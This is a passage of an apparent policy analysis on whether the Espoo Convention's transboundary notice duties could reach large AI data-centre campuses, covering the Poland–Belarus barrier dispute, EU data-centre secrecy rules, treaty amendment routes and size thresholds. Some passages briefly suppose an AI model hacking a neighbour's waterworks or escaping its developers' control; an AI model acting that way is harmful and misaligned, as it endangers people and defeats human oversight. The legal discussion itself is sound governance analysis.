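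Belarus made a submission against Poland under the Espoo Convention. In June 2022 the Belarusian Ministry of Natural Resources and Environmental Protection also claimed, in *UNESCO hears Belarus' voice amidst noise of Polish construction work*, that Poland's construction work served political goals and broke several international environmental agreements. The foreign minister, Vladimir Makei, expressed "utmost concern" to other countries' national commissions for UNESCO in *Letter by the Foreign Minister, Chair of the National Commission for UNESCO*.

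Environmental groups in Poland took their own complaint to the European Commission. Greenpeace's *Stop the wall at the Polish-Belarusian border* (2022) argues that the authorities skipped every necessary step in the procedure for protecting the forest, and that citing national security did not excuse them under EU nature law. More than six months later, the Commission had not replied.

Poland did better under the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty. The Council of Europe's *Fence Construction on the Polish-Belarusian Border* records that the treaty's Bureau dismissed a complaint in autumn 2022 because it was satisfied that the government's response had covered the issues. Poland had told the Council of Europe that environmental officials attended every meeting of the team responsible for the barrier and recommended ways to limit the damage during and after construction.

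That response makes it harder to argue that the barrier was too sensitive for a notice. Poland explained to an international body, in a document that is now public, how it had taken nature into account. It could have sent Belarus much the same account without the positions of sensors and patrols. Its real difficulty was probably delay, since consulting could have meant waiting months for comments from the government it was defending itself against. Delay is a serious objection in an emergency, but Article 2(8) has no exception for urgency.

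Poland also has a defence that doesn't rely on Article 2(8), because Appendix I has no entry for border barriers. The nearest entry is the deforestation of large areas, but a cleared strip 10 metres wide along all 186 km would cover 186 hectares, about 0.1% of the forest. The main worry is that the barrier divides the forest, however many trees are felled. If the barrier is not on the list, Belarus would have to rely on the weaker duty to discuss an unlisted project when a neighbour asks.

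The Implementation Committee has drawn up findings and recommendations on Poland's compliance. The EU and its member states responded at a working group in December 2025 and referred back to that response at UNECE's next working group, in June 2026. They did not repeat the Committee's conclusions, but they defended Poland both times, so the Committee probably did not clear Poland completely.

In the June statement, the EU and its members stressed the need to protect the Union's external borders against "military and hybrid threats" and said that Article 2(8) covers "such projects". It isn't certain which projects they meant, because they had begun with the barrier but had just declared full support for East Shield, a newer Polish scheme. The Polish government's *The environmental component of the East Shield* (2026) presents part of that scheme as a natural barrier, made by changing how foresters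 manage border areas and by restoring ecosystems and wetlands, alongside the country's deterrence and defence programme.

It is also unclear what "covers" means for a clause about information. If the EU meant only that Poland may withhold military details, few governments would disagree, but that would not excuse a failure to notify. A wider reading that did excuse it would help Poland much more, but could also be used against the EU's own members. Lithuania has spent fifteen years demanding proper documents about the Ostrovets nuclear plant, and Belarus could easily call a reactor or a radioactive waste store a matter of national security.

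The EU and its members make up 28 of the Convention's 45 Parties, so their view matters, but it doesn't settle what the treaty means. In international law, the parties' later practice counts towards a treaty's interpretation when it shows that they agree, and Belarus clearly does not agree. There seems to be no public record yet of any decision on Poland at the December 2026 Meeting of the Parties.

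The two countries have also carried on the dispute at UNESCO. Experts from UNESCO and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) visited the forest from 18 to 27 March 2024. Two days later a Belarusian deputy minister announced that they had confirmed the barrier's harmful effects, according to BelTA's *UNESCO mission confirms negative impact of Poland's fence on Belovezhskaya Pushcha ecosystems* (2024). The experts' report, UNESCO and IUCN's *Sprawozdanie z wspólnej misji Centrum Światowego Dziedzictwa oraz Międzynarodowej Unii Ochrony Przyrody* (2024), is dated April 2024, after the minister's announcement. IUCN's *Białowieża Forest* (2025) rates the outlook for the site as "critical", though the rating covers all the threats to the forest, not only the barrier.

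In July 2026 Belarus asked UNESCO to mediate its dialogue with Poland (Reform.news, *Belarus Asks UNESCO to Mediate Dialogue With Poland*). Poland's environment ministry answered that nature remained a priority while the state also ensured its security (Gazeta.pl, *Białoruś żąda mediatora do rozmów z Polską. Chodzi o barierę na granicy*). On 27 November the Belarusian foreign minister said his government had invited Polish representatives to consultations during another UNESCO mission in 2027 (SB News, *Belarus invites Poland to assess impact of border fence on Belovezhskaya Pushcha*, from Belarusian state media). If Poland accepts, the consultations will take place about five years after it finished its border barrier.

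### What the EU keeps confidential about data centres

The EU already has a reporting scheme for data centres, and its rules on access give some idea of what companies and governments want to hide. Under a regulation of March 2024, operators must report to a European database if a site's computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power is 2,000 times that size. Operators report energy demand and consumption, water input and the reuse of waste heat, among other things. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a commentary by London barristers, sets out who may see the results:

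| Who | Access |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Figures for every site |
| A member state | Figures for each site on its own territory |
| Other member states | National and EU totals |
| The public | National and EU totals |

A neighbouring government therefore sees no more than an ordinary citizen does. Germany could not use the database to look up the water consumption of a Dutch data centre on the estuary they share. Germany and the Netherlands are close allies with a common court, and the figures concern electricity and water, so expecting governments with weaker ties to exchange chip numbers would be optimistic.

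The regulation treats all figures for individual sites as commercially confidential. According to press reports cited by Landmark Chambers, this clause followed comments from Microsoft and from DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The barristers add that both asked for other changes they didn't get, and that the Commission consulted many others.

Microsoft argued that competitors could use data on electricity use and traffic to see where demand was strongest and so where to invest. It also argued that an attacker could work out from total bandwidth how much traffic would overwhelm a site, and from detailed server traffic whether an attack was working. Microsoft also mentioned sites that hold government data and whose locations are highly confidential. The security argument is a convincing reason to keep bandwidth secret, but it is much harder to see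 how an attacker would use a site's annual water consumption, which the regulation also protects.

Landmark Chambers doubts that a blanket secrecy rule is compatible with the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to environmental information. Aarhus permits commercial secrecy, but officials must interpret the exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. The EU's Court of Justice has held that they must do so case by case. The Aarhus compliance committee found Slovakia in breach because its nuclear authority had declared whole categories of information secret, with no discretion to release any of them. The EU's clause on data centres looks similar. The Commission did not rely on the Aarhus exception for public security, which might have been easier to defend for some of the figures.

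Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention gives governments more room for secrecy than the Aarhus Convention does, because it doesn't require them to weigh competing interests. But most European Parties are bound by both treaties. A government could leave the generators' emissions out of a notice under Article 2(8) and then have to release them when a resident asks, because the Aarhus exception for commercial secrecy doesn't cover emissions information that is relevant to protecting the environment. Aarhus also forbids discrimination by nationality or domicile, so a resident of the neighbouring state could make the same request.

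### What a notice about an AI campus would give away

Only some facts about a campus are already easy to find. The right-hand column below is partly a judgement, because the EU scheme provides evidence on energy and water but little on chips, owners or customers.

| Item | What outsiders can learn already | Reasons for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Visible by satellite once work starts, and often in planning files | Weak after that, except for secret government sites |
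| Power | Permits, and estimates from cooling equipment | Rivals can judge demand, and attackers can pick important sites |
| Cooling and water | Equipment on the roof or in the yard, and water permits | Commercial, according to the EU scheme |
| Chip numbers | Rough estimates from the power supply | Reveal purchases and computing capacity |
| Owner | Usually public | Weak, unless the buyer is hiding behind another company |
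| Customer | Only what the companies announce | Contracts, and military or intelligence work |

Before a developer has bought the land, the location may be its most valuable secret, since sellers would raise their prices and competitors might bid for the same grid connection. Once the planning application is public, telling a foreign government does almost no further commercial harm. The Convention's deadline for notice is when the Party of origin informs its own public, and notice given then avoids most of this problem. If notice were due earlier, the state would have to disclose the location while the developer may still need it kept secret.

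The information needed to assess environmental harm is among the less sensitive. Officials need the site's location and the size of its generators to predict air pollution, but they don't need to know who rents the chips. A government worried about powerful AI would most like to know how many chips there are and who the customer is, and the other side will be keenest to protect those facts.

A notice that gives a campus's power capacity lets a neighbouring state estimate how much computing hardware the site will hold, without the developer having to disclose any purchase orders. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest campuses in November 2026 had between about 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If a notice gave only a figure of 1,000 MW of IT power, the neighbour could work out that the site would probably hold between 790,000 and 1.24 million H100-equivalents, or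 more if the chips were newer. That estimate is good enough to distinguish a very large campus from an ordinary one.

A short notice would give a site's approximate location, power demand and timetable, along with a contact, and leave out chips and customers. The main argument for it is that companies would have less to object to and officials would have fewer reasons to delay it for legal review. It would also contain little that a rival couldn't estimate from satellite images a few months later. The drawback is that the recipient would learn little about the site's purpose and would have to ask.

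Governments could instead share the sensitive figures in confidence, as operators do with the European Commission. That would address Microsoft's worry about competitors. It would protect national security much less, because the government receiving the figures may be the one the sender wants to keep them from.

### If every large campus is a security matter

A government could avoid even a short notice by declaring that any large AI campus concerns national security. The claim would have some basis, since AI has military uses, some data centres hold government data, and a defence ministry may rent part of an otherwise commercial site. If the EU can invoke Article 2(8) for projects on the scale of a border defence programme, a government could try the same for an AI campus. Microsoft raised a similar problem with the EU's energy rules, which make an exception for data centres used for defence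 and civil protection. It complained that nobody had made clear who decides whether a site qualifies, or whether the operator decides for itself.

The EU's current directive on environmental assessment sets a useful limit. It lets a member state exempt a project on defence grounds only if defence is the project's sole purpose. A commercial campus that rents a tenth of its chips to the army would not qualify, but a data centre inside a military base would. An operator could partly avoid this limit by putting the army's chips in a separate building and applying for permission separately, but the rest of the campus would still need a notice.

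The narrow reading of Article 2(8) also helps, because it lets a state withhold some details and still send the notice. A notice that gives a site's region and power but withholds the customer's name under a specific secrets law is still useful. From it, the neighbour learns that a campus is planned and which information will be hard to get. The neighbour can also check the secrecy claim against what is already public. If a campus's owner has just announced it to investors, a government that refuses to confirm its location will struggle to explain what harm a notice would do.

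None of this would stop a government from hiding its largest campus if it sees the campus as a decisive military asset and is willing to be criticised for the secrecy. The Implementation Committee can question a claim that the information must stay secret, but it cannot order anyone to hand it over.

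## Which legal route could bring AI campuses under a notice duty, and whom it would bind

The Convention protects the environment, so a government that wants notice of a neighbour's AI capacity would first have to argue that harm from an AI system is an environmental impact. If that argument fails, states could add data centres to Appendix I, make an agreement among a few neighbours, or write a separate treaty on AI. General international law also requires states to warn each other of some projects, even if they have never joined the Convention.

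### Can harm from an AI system be a "transboundary impact"?

The physical effects of a campus are easily covered, because UNECE's text counts effects on air, water, soil and climate as impacts, along with effects on human health and safety. Exhaust from a campus's generators or warm water from its cooling system can qualify if it crosses a border. Effects on the electricity grid can also qualify, for example if a campus draws so much power that a coal plant in the next country runs longer and people nearby breathe dirtier air. Higher electricity prices are a weaker case, because social and economic effects count only when they result from changes to the environment.

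Harm from what the computers do is much harder to bring under the Convention. Suppose a model running at a campus in one country breaks into the control system of a waterworks in the next, and people there fall ill. A lawyer for the second country could make a respectable case that the Convention applies. Illness is an effect on human health, it isn't "exclusively of a global nature" because it happened in a particular place, and the chips that ran the model are across the border. The Convention also covers projects whose main danger is an unlikely disaster, such as nuclear reactors.

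The lawyer could add that a general term in an old treaty, such as "safety", can cover new things. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a river for "comercio". It held that the word now covered carrying tourists, because governments that choose a general term for a long-lasting treaty must expect its meaning to change.

The other side has the better arguments. The treaty treats health and safety as part of the environment, and its preamble is about the environmental consequences of economic activity. In the waterworks example the water changes, but a model that emptied bank accounts or wiped a hospital's records would do harm without affecting air, water or soil. If any route to human injury were enough, a government could demand talks about a rifle factory because someone might carry the rifles across the border.

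Harm is also hard to attribute to the campus itself. The authority approves buildings and generators, but whether anyone is harmed depends on later decisions about which models to train, how to test them and who may use them. The Implementation Committee's view that a state must notify unless it can exclude significant harm doesn't solve this problem, because nobody could exclude harm from a powerful general-purpose model. Every large campus would therefore require notice to every other Party, and officials would have nothing left to assess.

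The worst case, in which developers lose control of a system that can act anywhere, also nearly falls under the exclusion for purely global effects. Describing such a disaster as many local ones added together does not distinguish it from climate change, which can be described the same way.

The argument is weaker still for training, because the model could cause harm from servers in a third country. Even if the training site counted as part of the harm's physical origin, the harm would still depend on the owner's decision to copy the model. A court might accept after the event that an AI system had caused a transboundary impact, but it is very unlikely to conclude from a planning application that a campus would cause one.

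### What the four routes would reach

A government concerned about powerful AI therefore needs a new rule or a different source of law. The four options differ in whom they bind and whether they could cover harm from AI systems as well as from the site.

| Route | Whom it binds | United States and China | Harm from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data centres to Appendix I | Parties that ratify the change | The United States could join now, but China could not | Only if the Parties also change the definitions |
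| Agreement between particular states | The states that make it | Only if they agree | Yes, if the states want it |
| General international law | Every state | Both | Doubtful |
| Separate AI agreement | The states that join | Only if they join | Yes |

### Adding data centres to Appendix I

Adding data centres to the Convention's appendices would require the same Article 14 procedure as amending the main articles, because the appendices are an integral part of the Convention. Any Party can propose an amendment, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least 90 days before the session that will discuss it. The Parties then try to reach consensus, and if they can't, a three-quarters majority of those voting can adopt the change. If all 44 member states' votes were cast, 33 would have to be in favour, six more than the EU's 27.

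After adoption, three-quarters of the Parties (34 of the current 45) must ratify the amendment. It comes into force 90 days later and binds only the Parties that have ratified it.

The Parties have changed the list of projects once, through the second amendment, which took more than 13 years to enter into force. They adopted it on 4 June 2004. Sweden was the first to ratify it, in March 2006, and only 14 Parties had done so by the end of 2009, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. Denmark's approval on 25 July 2017, the thirty-first, brought the amendment into force that October. It now has 37 Parties, most recently North Macedonia, which ratified it in September 2025.

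The delay probably arose because changing a treaty is a low priority for most parliaments, not because governments were hostile to the additions. These were things like pig farms and power lines, which most governments already assessed at home. An entry for AI data centres would be more controversial, because governments are competing to attract them.

The next regular session should be in late 2029. An amendment adopted then and ratified at the same speed would come into force in spring 2043. Governments could move faster. A Party can request an earlier session, which takes place if a third of the Parties support the request within six months, and 34 parliaments could ratify the amendment within a year. But many campuses would open before even a quick amendment took effect.

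The new entry would still be useful for environmental purposes, because it would settle whether to count a campus's backup generators together and prompt planning officials to consider neighbouring states. But a campus with clean power and dry coolers would usually remain exempt, because it would be unlikely to cause significant harm across the border. To cover the risks of AI itself, the Parties would also have to rewrite the definitions in Article 1. Many governments that would accept an entry for large data centres would refuse to turn an environmental treaty into one about technology and security.

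The amendment would bind Portugal and cover the Sines campus only if Portugal ratified it. It would not cover any of the five largest campuses in Epoch AI's November ranking, which are all in the United States.

### Why China cannot join yet

The United States belongs to UNECE and could ratify the Convention now. China doesn't belong, so it could join only through the first amendment, which the Parties adopted in Sofia on 27 February 2001 to let in any UN member state. That amendment came into force in August 2014 and 40 of the 45 Parties have ratified it, but no state outside UNECE can use it.

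Under Article 17(3), the Meeting of the Parties may not even consider an outside application until the amendment is in force for every state and organisation that was a Party on the day it was adopted. Five Parties have not ratified the amendment. Three of them, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, became Parties after that day, so the condition doesn't cover them. The other two, Armenia and the United Kingdom, could each keep outside states out indefinitely by not ratifying.

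Other governments have pressed them to move faster. The Convention's Bureau, which steers work between sessions, asked the head of UNECE to write to the environment and foreign ministers of both countries, according to UNECE's agenda. In its June 2026 statements to UNECE, the EU appealed to the two countries and also supported Armenia's environment minister as a candidate to chair the high-level segment of the December session. UN Today had expressed hope that the opening would coincide with the Convention's 35th anniversary in 2026.

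EcoLur's *National Assembly Adopts Legislative Package Amending EIA Law* reports that Armenia changed its environmental assessment law on 18 June, partly to meet its obligations under the Convention. But this domestic reform was not a ratification. Neither country is on the United Nations' status list for the 2001 amendment, and there was no public sign by 5 December 2026 that either had ratified it.

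Once the Convention opens, each applicant will still need the Meeting's approval. The experience of the Water Convention, a UNECE treaty on shared rivers and lakes, suggests who might apply. Its Parties agreed in 2003 to open it, and outside countries could join from March 2016, after every existing Party had ratified the change. By October 2024, 14 had joined: 12 African countries, Iraq and Panama, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–25 October 2024* (2024). A global Espoo Convention would probably also attract countries that want help with shared rivers and cross-border pollution, rather than the leading AI powers. It could still matter for AI campuses in a few places. For example, Malaysia and Singapore could both join, and the campuses around Johor Bahru are close enough to Singapore for their exhaust to reach it.

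### What withdrawal leaves in place

A government that joined the Convention could later leave to avoid scrutiny of a campus. But under Article 19, Articles 3 to 6 would still apply to any project that the state had already notified its neighbours about or that a neighbour had already asked to discuss.

The protection leaves out Article 7, so the neighbour loses its right to ask for monitoring after construction. It also covers only projects for which a notice or request was made before the withdrawal took effect. A government could announce its withdrawal, wait 90 days, and then reveal its next campus. It could also argue that the later phases of a campus were new projects.

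However, a Party can't withdraw from a single entry in Appendix I. It would have to leave the whole Convention and lose its own right to be notified about its neighbours' reactors and refineries. An entry for AI campuses would therefore be a little more secure than a separate AI agreement, which a government could leave without losing anything else.

### Agreements between particular states

Two neighbours could act much sooner, using Article 2(5) for a single campus or Article 8 to cover future campuses as well. Article 8 allows Parties to carry out their duties through bilateral or multilateral agreements "or other arrangements", and an arrangement between two ministries may not need a vote in parliament. Appendix VI suggests what it could contain, including joint assessments, joint monitoring and measuring devices calibrated against each other.

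An agreement under Article 8 may be stricter than the Convention, so the Netherlands and Germany could promise each other notice of every data centre above a certain size near the Eemshaven estuary. They could also agree to include the number of chips in the notice. Article 8 covers agreements to implement the Convention, which doesn't deal with chips, but two states can make promises to each other without relying on Article 8. For the same reason, the United States and Canada could agree on notice for campuses near their border even though only Canada is a Party.

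But these agreements bind only the states that make them, and those will mostly be friendly neighbours. Ten countries that each wanted notice from all the others would also need 45 bilateral agreements, or one agreement that all ten accept.

EU members could take a quicker route by adding data centres to the EIA Directive's list of projects that always need an assessment. This would bring all data centres under the directive's own notice rule. An amendment to a directive doesn't need 27 separate ratifications, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that ignores its judgments, which no body under the Convention can do. For environmental harm between EU countries, this looks better than amending Appendix I. But the European Commission's June 2026 proposal for faster permits goes in the opposite direction.

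### The duty under general international law

States must give each other some warning of dangerous projects even without a treaty. This duty is part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, so it applies to the United States, China and Malaysia as well as to the Convention's Parties.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice about two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. But it left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. Neither country was a Party to the Espoo Convention, so Argentina couldn't rely on the Convention's more detailed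 requirements.

The Court also found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, although that duty came from a 1975 treaty between the two countries. One of the mills had been running for more than two years by the time of the judgment. Argentina wanted it dismantled, but the Court held that its finding of a breach was a sufficient remedy.

In 2015, the International Court of Justice ruled on notice under customary law in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state must first check whether its project risks significant harm across the border and, if so, carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm. The Court applied these duties to any activity that carries such a risk, not only to industry, so they could cover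 a data centre.

The outcome shows how little this protects a neighbour that wants early notice. Nicaragua had been dredging the San Juan river, which runs along part of the border. The Court found that the dredging posed no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua owed neither an assessment nor a notice. Costa Rica had built a road of nearly 160 km, most of it beside the river, without assessing the effects. The Court rejected Costa Rica's plea of emergency and found that it should have made an assessment. The Court therefore saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua.

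Customary notice comes later than notice under the Convention because it follows the assessment instead of starting alongside it. Customary law also has no list of projects that require notice, and it doesn't tie notice to the date when the public is informed. The duty is most useful for a campus that draws heavily on a shared river in a country outside the Convention, such as one on the American side of the Rio Grande. Even there, it is difficult to enforce. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, and the Chinese government has never accepted it, so a neighbour could usually bring a case against either country only with that country's consent or under a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction.

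### Applying the customary duty to AI

*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm*, the preprint on 247 AI projects, estimates that the projects shifted 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of water use across borders in their first year, and concludes that this is enough to engage the customary duty to prevent harm. The water figure isn't very persuasive, because the total for all 247 projects is only 1.78 million cubic metres, less than a fifth of the Espoo threshold for one groundwater scheme. A worldwide total also can't establish that one state's activity endangers another, which is the legal test.

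The carbon argument is stronger under customary law than under the Convention. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate system, so customary law doesn't exclude harm just because it is global. It remains unclear whom a government should notify about emissions that affect everybody.

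For harm from AI systems themselves, the most promising text is the International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished them in 2001. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, which suits worries about AI better than the Convention's test of "likely" harm. They apply even if the states don't share a border, so Japan could be entitled to a warning from Portugal. They would also make the state of origin wait up to six months for a reply before it authorised the project.

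But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission explains in its commentary that a stockpile of weapons can fall under the articles because the explosives might blow up by accident, a danger that lies in the nature of the materials, but not merely because someone may use the weapons in a war. By analogy, the articles would not cover the deliberate use of cyberweapons that a government built at its campus. A system that escaped its developers' control would be closer to the accidental explosion. The Commission was thinking of explosions, floods and fumes, so a lawyer would still have to show that harm done through computer networks is physical.

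The articles are not a treaty either, though the UN General Assembly has commended them to governments. Parts of them reflect customary law, but the six-month wait probably doesn't.

Customary law can require a state to warn others of a danger it knows about. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held Albania responsible because it knew of mines in its waters and did not warn the British warships that struck them. A government that learned of an AI system out of control on its territory might have a similar duty to warn the states in danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would support that, since it bases a duty to act against such threats on the right to life. But this duty would arise long after the campus had opened, so it wouldn't require anyone to give notice of plans to build one.

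### A separate agreement on AI

A new agreement could avoid most of these difficulties. It could use a trigger that fits the concern, such as the amount of computing at a site, and require notice to every member instead of only the nearest ones. It could adopt the Convention's early notice, fixed time for a reply, consultation and reasoned decision without requiring proof of environmental harm. The United States and China could join from the beginning, and their entry would not depend on any decision by Armenia or the United Kingdom.

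The treaty would bind only the states that joined, however, and those with the largest campuses have the most to disclose. If it had to wait for all the important states to ratify it, it might never come into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never come into force. An agreement could instead start with a few willing states and let others join later, but without the United States it would miss all five of the largest sites.

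The EU would be an obvious sponsor for early notice, but it has defended the secrecy clause and expressed doubts about an AI task force, which suggests little enthusiasm. Apart from the talks on assessment software, AI has come up around the Convention as a growing source of demand for minerals, in Geneva Environment Network's *Critical Minerals for a Sustainable Energy Transition* (2026). UNECE also reported a persistent gap between the Convention's budget and its members' pledges, and warned that the gap could recur in 2027–2029. Governments that don't fully fund the existing work are unlikely to volunteer for a long negotiation about data centres.

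The EU already requires early notice of some AI development. Under its AI Act, a company must tell the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training computation, or when the company knows that it will. The notice concerns a model rather than a site, and other countries don't receive it. Still, it suggests that European governments don't object to early notice as such.

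A closer equivalent was a US executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report large computing clusters to the federal government, including their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could quickly bring back such a rule, but other governments would have to allow for the next president revoking it.

Companies would probably resist wide disclosure. Microsoft's objections to publishing figures for individual sites in Europe would apply even more strongly to a notice sent to a rival government. According to *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm*, fewer than one in five of the companies behind the projects currently disclose emissions project by project, and only 7% report water use.

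Rival governments have nevertheless agreed to exchange sensitive notices when silence seemed more dangerous. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch. Each side would probably have detected the other's launches anyway, so the notices gave away little, and they reduced the risk that a test would look like an attack. An AI campus is also hard to hide once construction starts, but a neighbour is unlikely to mistake the construction for an attack, so notice has a smaller immediate benefit. A government would have to value advance notice of its neighbour's campuses enough to give notice of its own.

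## Drafting a size-based notice duty for AI campuses

A government required to announce its own campuses will want to know exactly which ones the duty covers and how much each notice will delay them. A drafter could keep much of the Espoo Convention's procedure but would have to replace its list of projects and its test of harm.

### What to measure

Appendix I measures each kind of project by something the developer has to work out anyway, such as a power station's heat output. A notice duty for AI campuses should do the same. It could measure a campus by total site power, IT power or computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

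Total power is the easiest measure to find, because the developer has to state it when asking for a grid connection. But it includes cooling as well as computing. To estimate peak total power, Epoch AI multiplies the power used for computing by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. A site with 100 MW in total would have about 83 MW for computing with a multiplier of 1.2, and 71 MW with 1.4. A less efficient site would therefore reach a total-power threshold with fewer chips than an efficient one.

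IT power avoids this problem, and engineers need the figure early to design the electrical supply. The text should refer to capacity, not consumption, because AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. If the text referred to consumption, an operator with 120 MW of capacity could claim to be under a 100 MW threshold.

H100-equivalents come closest to what a foreign government wants to know, but a developer may not have chosen its chips when it applies for permission. The unit also has more than one definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, Epoch's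 definition uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. A new chip that is especially good at 8-bit arithmetic would count as more H100-equivalents under Epoch's definition than under the draft treaty's.

The American reporting rule of October 2023 covered clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking above 100 gigabits a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about half as many in 8-bit, so the size of cluster covered depends heavily on which arithmetic is used in the definition. IT power is therefore the better main unit, with H100-equivalents as a supplement.

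### How many sites each threshold would catch

No single public dataset covers planned sites at every size threshold, so the estimates below combine several. Sightline Climate (2026), a research company, counted 777 data centres of more than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. For sites of more than 100 MW, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives 377 proposals from 2021 to 2025, and its *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) adds 84 from the first half of 2026. The evidence for larger sites is weaker because it comes from *Every data center we're tracking* by DC Radar, an anonymous website.

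| Threshold | Planned sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 777 | Announced from January 2024 to early 2026 |
| 100 MW | 461 | Proposed from 2021 to mid-2026 |
| 300 MW | At least 50 | Listed as proposed or under construction |
| 1,000 MW | At least 23 | Listed as proposed or under construction |

These counts aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and don't consistently separate IT power from total power. All of them include some data centres that aren't for AI. DC Radar is also out of date in places, and still lists Colossus 2 at 302 MW, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Its count at 1,000 MW is almost certainly too low, since the 127 proposals that Uptime Institute found for 2025 average about 1,400 MW.

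Many of these sites will never be built. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and expects only half of the built sites to reach their planned power. Developers often announce several projects in parallel to see which can get permits and power fastest, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that Sightline's list leans towards speculative projects from inexperienced developers.

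A worldwide agreement with a 100 MW threshold would produce about 170 notices a year, or roughly three a week, if proposals continued at the current rate and all got far enough to need one. A threshold of 50 MW would roughly double the work and bring in more ordinary data centres. A threshold of 1,000 MW would create very little work, but only two existing sites would reach it. It also wouldn't require France to notify Germany of the 500 MW data centre that, according to DC Radar, Microsoft plans at Petit-Landau, a French village beside the Rhine.

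A 100 MW site is also large enough to matter. The five largest campuses have about 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, 100 MW of IT power would support 79,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents, or about 56,000 to 103,000 if the 100 MW is total power. The largest site in the world had 100,000 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Thresholds in published AI treaties

Most published AI treaty proposals that limit hardware set far lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which leave their thresholds open. The other four are MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. All four ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. Three also limit hardware, and the table converts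 those limits into approximate numbers of H100s where necessary.

| Proposal | Training ban (operations) | Hardware that needs a licence or monitoring | Hardware ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | More than 16 H100-equivalents | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ a second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ a second (10,000 H100s) |
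| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ a second (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ a second (100,000 H100s) |

Running at full speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's training limit in under three hours and the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in about four months. A notice threshold of 100 MW is close to the level at which Aguirre would ban the hardware.

MIRI's draft treaty would give each state 120 days from entry into force to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in facilities declared to an international body. Each state would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. But the article on declarations doesn't require notice of a plan to build, so other states might first hear officially of a new campus two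 weeks before its chips arrived.

An appendix to the draft describes less demanding first steps. In one, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres. This is closer to early notice, though it covers systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues present it as one hypothetical path and don't recommend it.

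*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is one of the four that set no threshold. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, so rules on AI development must cover small data centres too. If that assumption is right, a company could train a very large model across twenty 50 MW sites without any of them reaching a 100 MW threshold.

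This is a bigger problem for the treaties than for early notice. The treaties are meant to limit AI development, or to check that states obey such limits, and one hidden cluster could defeat them. Early notice only has to give governments time to ask questions about the largest sites. It can miss small sites and still be useful, as long as nobody treats the notices as a complete record of a country's AI capacity.

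### Size alone, or size and likely harm

A duty to notify neighbouring states of AI campuses would achieve very little if it kept the Convention's test of likely significant harm, because a government that didn't want to notify could always conclude that harm was unlikely. Size alone is a better trigger, because officials who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree that a site has 400 MW.

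A notice duty based on size alone could burden ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise this objection to declaring every data centre above about 5 MW. More than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI in 2024, so most of the declared sites would contain no AI chips. Some would run classified government networks.

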